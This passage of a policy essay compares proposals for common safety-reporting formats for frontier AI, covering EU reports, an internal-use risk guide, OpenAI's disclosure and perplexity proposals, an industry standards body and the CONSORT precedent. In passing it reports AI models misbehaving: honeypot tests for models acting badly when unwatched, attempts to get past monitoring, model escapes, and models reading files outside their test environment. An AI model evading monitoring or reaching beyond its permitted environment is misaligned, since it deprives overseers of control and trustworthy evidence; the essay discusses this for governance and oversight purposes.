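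STREAM already includes many of these details, but a summary in the EU Model Report would cover risks beyond biology and chemistry and would be backed by a regulator. The EU is also a sensible place to start because companies face the largest fines there. For the company in the example, the maximum European fine is $60 million, far above the maximum for a violation in California or South Korea. The company will probably take the most care over its European report and reuse the contents elsewhere.

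The main weakness is that the EU Model Report is confidential. Officials in Tokyo could not read the summary unless the company sent it to them, the AI Office had permission to share it, or somebody published it. Christoph also acknowledges that countries with their own AI industries may prefer domestic rules, even expensive ones, because these help them build local expertise. Qualified evaluators are also scarce, so a well-designed summary might often describe a limited evaluation.

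He wanted the AI Office to publish a template before its enforcement powers began in August 2026, but it does not appear to have done so. The form in the Code's transparency chapter could serve as a starting point. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies use it to record a model's licence, technical specifications, uses and datasets. Test results are much harder to record on a form than licence terms.

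### One report on internal use

Reports on models that a company uses internally have a more developed template. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) is a guide written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. It is meant to let a company satisfy California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code with a single report. All three sets of rules leave companies wide discretion over what the report contains.

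The report addresses two threats, a model that misbehaves on its own and an insider who misuses, sabotages or steals one. For each, the company presents evidence under three headings:

- means, or whether the model or person could do the harm and hide it;
- motive, or whether they are inclined to;
- opportunity, or whether permissions and monitoring would let them.

When the risk is that a model misbehaves, evidence on means includes its scores on software and AI research tasks. Evidence on motive includes "honeypot" tests, which give the model what looks like an unwatched chance to misbehave, and any bad behaviour the company has seen in practice. Evidence on opportunity includes what the model can access and whether anyone has tried to get past the monitoring.

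This division would help readers because the three arguments hold for different lengths of time. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments from a lack of means to fail first, since models keep improving. METR's agreement with Anthropic in October rested mainly on an argument of this kind. In a report with these headings, readers could see at once that the case was strong on means and weaker on motive and opportunity.

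Under the guide, a company reports when it starts using a system internally that is riskier than any it has released. If something later undermines its safety argument, it sends an update within 14 days. Otherwise it reports every three months, in case many small changes have added up. If the company in the example used its larger model internally for four months before release and followed the default schedule in California's law, it would have to send the state at least one summary in that time. It could reuse much of that text in the EU Model Report at launch.

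Delaney and colleagues recommend putting information on insider threats in a confidential annex, because a description of how a company vets and watches its staff could help a disloyal employee. They also want each report to give the strongest arguments against its own conclusion and to explain why any item is missing. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the company neglected a test or had good reason to think it uninformative.

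Some of the proposed measurements are less standard than they look. One is the share of software tasks in a company's own codebase that a model can complete. The guide concedes that this share is hard to define, since companies could count tasks differently or allow different amounts of human help. Two companies could therefore both report 60 per cent while measuring quite different things.

A more serious problem is that the safety standard can loosen over time. The company has to show that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available AI systems and other tools. As public models become more dangerous, the same internal model would pass more easily, even though it had become no safer. If the company also reported a fixed description of what the model can do, readers could see that the standard had loosened.

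The guide also defines internal use more narrowly than Charnock and colleagues, who include any model that does privileged work. Delaney and colleagues include a released model only if the company uses it with greater capabilities, wider access or weaker safeguards. Two groups with similar aims defined the term differently within the same year, and a common form would have to choose one definition.

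No regulator appears to have adopted the guide. The guide encourages regulators or industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum to turn it into templates once companies start filing. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, so state officials could still do so before the first summaries arrive.

### OpenAI's call for common measurements

By September 2026, OpenAI was also asking for common standards. On 16 September it published its own rules for disclosing misaligned behaviour, along with six previously unreported incidents. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* quotes the company as saying that no industry-wide framework for such disclosures existed. Under OpenAI's rules, researchers report a case to senior safety and alignment staff, who decide whether to investigate further. Disclosure therefore still depends heavily on the company's judgment,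 although OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators.

Five days later, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called on the United States to lead work on international standards. According to NDTV Profit, the proposal covers capability measurements, progress towards self-improving AI, human oversight of automated research, and incident reports with common severity levels and thresholds. National AI safety institutes would work on these together. Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways*, adds that OpenAI wants the standards to cover incidents in tests as well as in real use.

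Severity levels would fill a gap in the EU's incident form, which has no common scale. They could also separate how serious an incident is from whether the law requires a report, two questions that were confused after the attack on Hugging Face. California decided that the event fell below its threshold, while OpenAI notified the European Commission. With a shared scale, California and the EU could have recorded the same severity and still applied different reporting rules.

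The scale would be difficult to write because officials would have to decide, for instance, whether an escape that does no damage is worse than a small theft. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* argues that vague definitions lead companies to report inconsistently, which makes the data hard to compare. It recommends precise definitions and would generally leave near misses to voluntary reporting, while GovAI would require companies to report them. The Forum is right that too many reports can hide the important ones. But its members, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in keeping the list of reportable incidents short.

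OpenAI's proposal would not by itself create licences, compulsory reviews before release or approval requirements. Critics may see this as a way to avoid stronger rules. Leaving out these requirements also makes agreement easier, since governments could use the same measurements whether or not they want to approve models.

OpenAI's next step was to suggest a particular number. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The figures OpenAI published are for log-perplexity, which for a passage of N tokens is

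L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(i),

where p(i) is the probability the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. A lower L means better prediction. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, a later model began to solve open mathematical problems, and OpenAI expects further major abilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits that they will not cross until they can monitor models better.

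L depends on choices that companies make differently, such as how to split text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, so that the sum of −log p(i) is 990 for both. If one company's software splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other's splits it into 1,100, their L values are 0.99 and 0.90. That gap is slightly larger than the one OpenAI reports between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but it comes entirely from how the text was split. Companies could avoid this particular problem by dividing the sum by the number of characters instead.

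Other problems would remain even with a common reporting form. OpenAI measured its models on text from its own internal code, which competitors do not have. Pachocki acknowledges that developers use different data, and that a model can become more capable by reasoning at length without any change in its perplexity. A safety institute could test every company's model on the same secret collection of text, but this would go beyond a common form.

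The Vanguard USA found no other developer that had agreed to use the measure. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders repeated the call for shared limits and benchmarks. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September and cited the competitive disadvantage of doing so. This is a fair argument for common standards, because a company that acts cautiously alone may lose customers to one that doesn't.

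The broader idea has some official support. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* describes a November declaration, the Paris call, in which six countries and ten companies agreed to disclose the capabilities, limitations and risks of frontier models and to develop common technical standards. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

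### A standards authority run by the companies

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also plan to write standards through their own body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI promised on 9 September to begin a voluntary effort "with or without government support". On 15 September it confirmed that it was working with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* then reported that the three hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

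Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* lists the parts of the authority's planned work that would affect reports: guidelines for reporting incidents, support for outside testing before release, qualifications for auditors, and definitions of what companies' voluntary safety commitments require in practice. Such definitions could help with disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI and its critics read the same promise differently. Members of the working group disagree about whether the authority should also run tests, because some think the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation lacks the resources.

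Google, OpenAI and Anthropic modelled their planned standards authority on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody has set out what enforcement powers the new body would have. The comparison with FINRA is also weak because brokers that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it and approves its rules. The companies had wanted federal oversight for the new body too, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

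Membership is also unsettled. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's report, adds that the first round of evaluations would probably not cover Meta or many developers of open models, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry worry that the authority could become a barrier to competitors, especially open-model developers with little say in the standards.

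That concern is reasonable, but a format used only by these three companies would miss the developers that disclose least, which may be just as important a problem. No launch appears to have taken place by early December.

### Specifications for the whole supply chain

The Appia Foundation has already started work, although on a much wider subject. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that supports open-source software, announced Appia in June. Appia's members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with manufacturers such as Siemens and Ericsson and the payments company Mastercard. Anthropic and Meta were not among the initial members.

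Appia plans to turn general standards, such as those of the International Organization for Standardization, into criteria that an assessor can check. One layer of specifications will contain requirements and guidance, and another will help assessors test whether a product meets them. If a model developer shows that it meets the relevant requirements, businesses that build on the model can reuse that evidence instead of assessing everything again.

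This would help with the unit of reporting. If a South Korean firm built an application on the larger model in the example, it could pass on the developer's evidence about the model and add its own about filters and users. Readers could then tell which part of the system each result described. But a mistake in the developer's evidence would be passed on to every business that relied on it.

OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what assessments of frontier models increasingly need to disclose: the system tested, its tools, the elicitation methods, the resources available and the checks on the results. The list closely resembles Christoph's and STREAM's, which suggests that people with different interests can agree on what a test report should contain.

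Appia is less certain to require these details. Many of its members want evidence for ordinary uses of AI in banking, factories and telephone networks, so severe risks may get little attention. The foundation also aims to establish whether a product conforms to a specification. If the published result is only a pass, readers won't see the differences they want to compare. The June announcement describes specifications that Appia will develop, so there is no frontier safety format to assess yet.

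### What CONSORT changed in medicine

Medicine offers better evidence on what a reporting format can achieve. Journal editors and researchers published the first CONSORT checklist in 1996 because reports of clinical trials often omitted basic facts about their methods. Many journals later endorsed it, so researchers could compare the trials in those journals with trials published elsewhere.

In a 2012 Cochrane review, Lucy Turner and colleagues combined 50 evaluations, covering more than 16,000 trials, to compare reports in journals that endorsed the CONSORT checklist with reports in other journals. One item on the checklist is whether the people enrolling patients could find out in advance which treatment the next patient would get, since they might then steer healthier patients towards the new drug. In endorsing journals, 45 per cent of reports adequately described how the researchers had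 concealed the next treatment, compared with 22 per cent elsewhere. Endorsing journals did better on 25 of the 27 measures, although the difference was statistically significant for only five.

CONSORT probably did not cause the whole gap, because better journals may be more likely to endorse a checklist and few of the evaluations adjusted for such differences. Even in the endorsing journals, more than half of the reports lacked this basic information. Endorsement often meant only that a journal recommended the checklist to its authors.

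A checklist alone does not ensure accurate reporting. Ben Goldacre and colleagues examined 67 trials in five leading journals that endorsed the CONSORT checklist. They reported in 2019 that 58 of the trials had outcome-reporting errors that needed correction. In some, the researchers had left out results they had promised to report or added others without saying so. Goldacre's team could detect this only because the researchers had recorded their planned outcomes before the trials ended.

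Frontier developers rarely publish their testing plans in advance. A company could therefore complete every field of a common reporting form for five tests and not mention a sixth that went badly. A common format would work much better if companies also registered their planned tests with a regulator or another outsider before they had the results.

The other difference is that a journal editor can refuse a paper until the authors supply what is missing, while a company can post a system card without anyone's approval. The AI Office comes closest to an editor because it can demand missing information, but it may not receive the report until the day the model goes on sale.

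### Objections to a fixed form

Some people worry that a common format would commit developers to current testing methods while the science is still changing. For example, a law requiring a human baseline for every biology test would already produce many uninformative numbers.

Christoph replies that a common reporting format is compatible with different test methods. A form can include a field for the baseline and the reason for choosing it, and a company can enter human experts one year and its previous model the next. Somebody still has to keep the form current, which is easier for a group of researchers than for a legislature. Researchers revised CONSORT in 2001, 2010 and 2025. Legislators could require companies to use a form and let an agency update it.

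The danger of box-ticking is a stronger objection, because the second version of the Hiroshima questionnaire already shows it. Requiring quantities would make empty answers harder to give. An entry such as "Two people, four hours, no access without filters" takes little longer to write than a tick, and readers can judge it. Companies could still enter false numbers, so outsiders would have to check some of them.

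Fixed fields could also lead companies to leave out the most useful parts of current reports. Anthropic's disclosure that its models had read files outside their test environment, for example, would not have fitted neatly into a table of scores. Companies could keep the full system card and attach the form as a summary. A regulator would have to make clear that completing the form does not excuse a company from reporting other serious findings.

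Critics also expect, with some reason, that a form will favour the firms that help write it. Delaney and colleagues say that many of their recommendations reflect assessments that developers such as Anthropic have already published, so Anthropic would find their template easier to complete than a company with different methods would. This bias is worst when a form requires particular tests or tools, and smaller when companies only have to report what they did, since any developer knows, for example, how many questions its test contained.

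Cost is a weaker objection for frontier developers, since much smaller companies have managed to publish the EU's training-data summaries.

A common format could also end up requiring only what the least willing countries and companies accept. Howell and Ifayemi warned of this in 2024, and the Hiroshima questionnaire gives their concern some support, since participants did not want anyone to score it. A developer that now writes 200 pages could decide that the official form is enough, even though a minimum format would allow it to publish more, particularly if lawyers use its voluntary disclosures against it.

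The trials that Turner and colleagues reviewed don't settle whether a common format would make good reports worse, because the medical reports were poor to begin with. System cards vary much more in quality. Even a modest compulsory form could improve Meta's or xAI's reports, but it could also give Anthropic an excuse to write less. Regulators could reduce that risk by raising the minimum requirements as ordinary practice improves.

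### Regulators or industry

Companies know their tests better than any regulator does, can change a standard in weeks, and can agree across borders without a treaty. These are good reasons to let them help design the reporting format. The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to find a consensus before the government became involved, according to Asianet Newsable.

An industry body cannot make Meta, xAI or a Chinese developer take part. It also has no right to see what a company leaves out, and its members are worse off whenever a required field makes their own products look dangerous. Regulators can compel companies to report and can check their answers against confidential records.

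Regulators have their own weaknesses. The AI Office is understaffed, and a new government can abruptly end a rule, as happened to Biden's executive order. Regulators acting on their own also tend to write separate forms. For example, no American state uses the EU's incident template.

The work might be better divided as it was for CONSORT, a checklist for reporting randomized trials. Independent researchers and journal editors wrote the checklist, and editors could require it without deciding which drugs were safe. For AI, safety institutes and outside evaluators could draft the reporting fields, companies could comment, and regulators could require companies to use the final format. Each government would still set its own thresholds and decide what risk to accept.

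Australia could be an early test of this approach. On 10 November its government said it would require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, allow independent evaluations and report incidents quickly. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement included no draft law, start date or threshold for which models are covered. Australian officials could therefore adopt fields that other regulators already use before companies build their reports around another national format.
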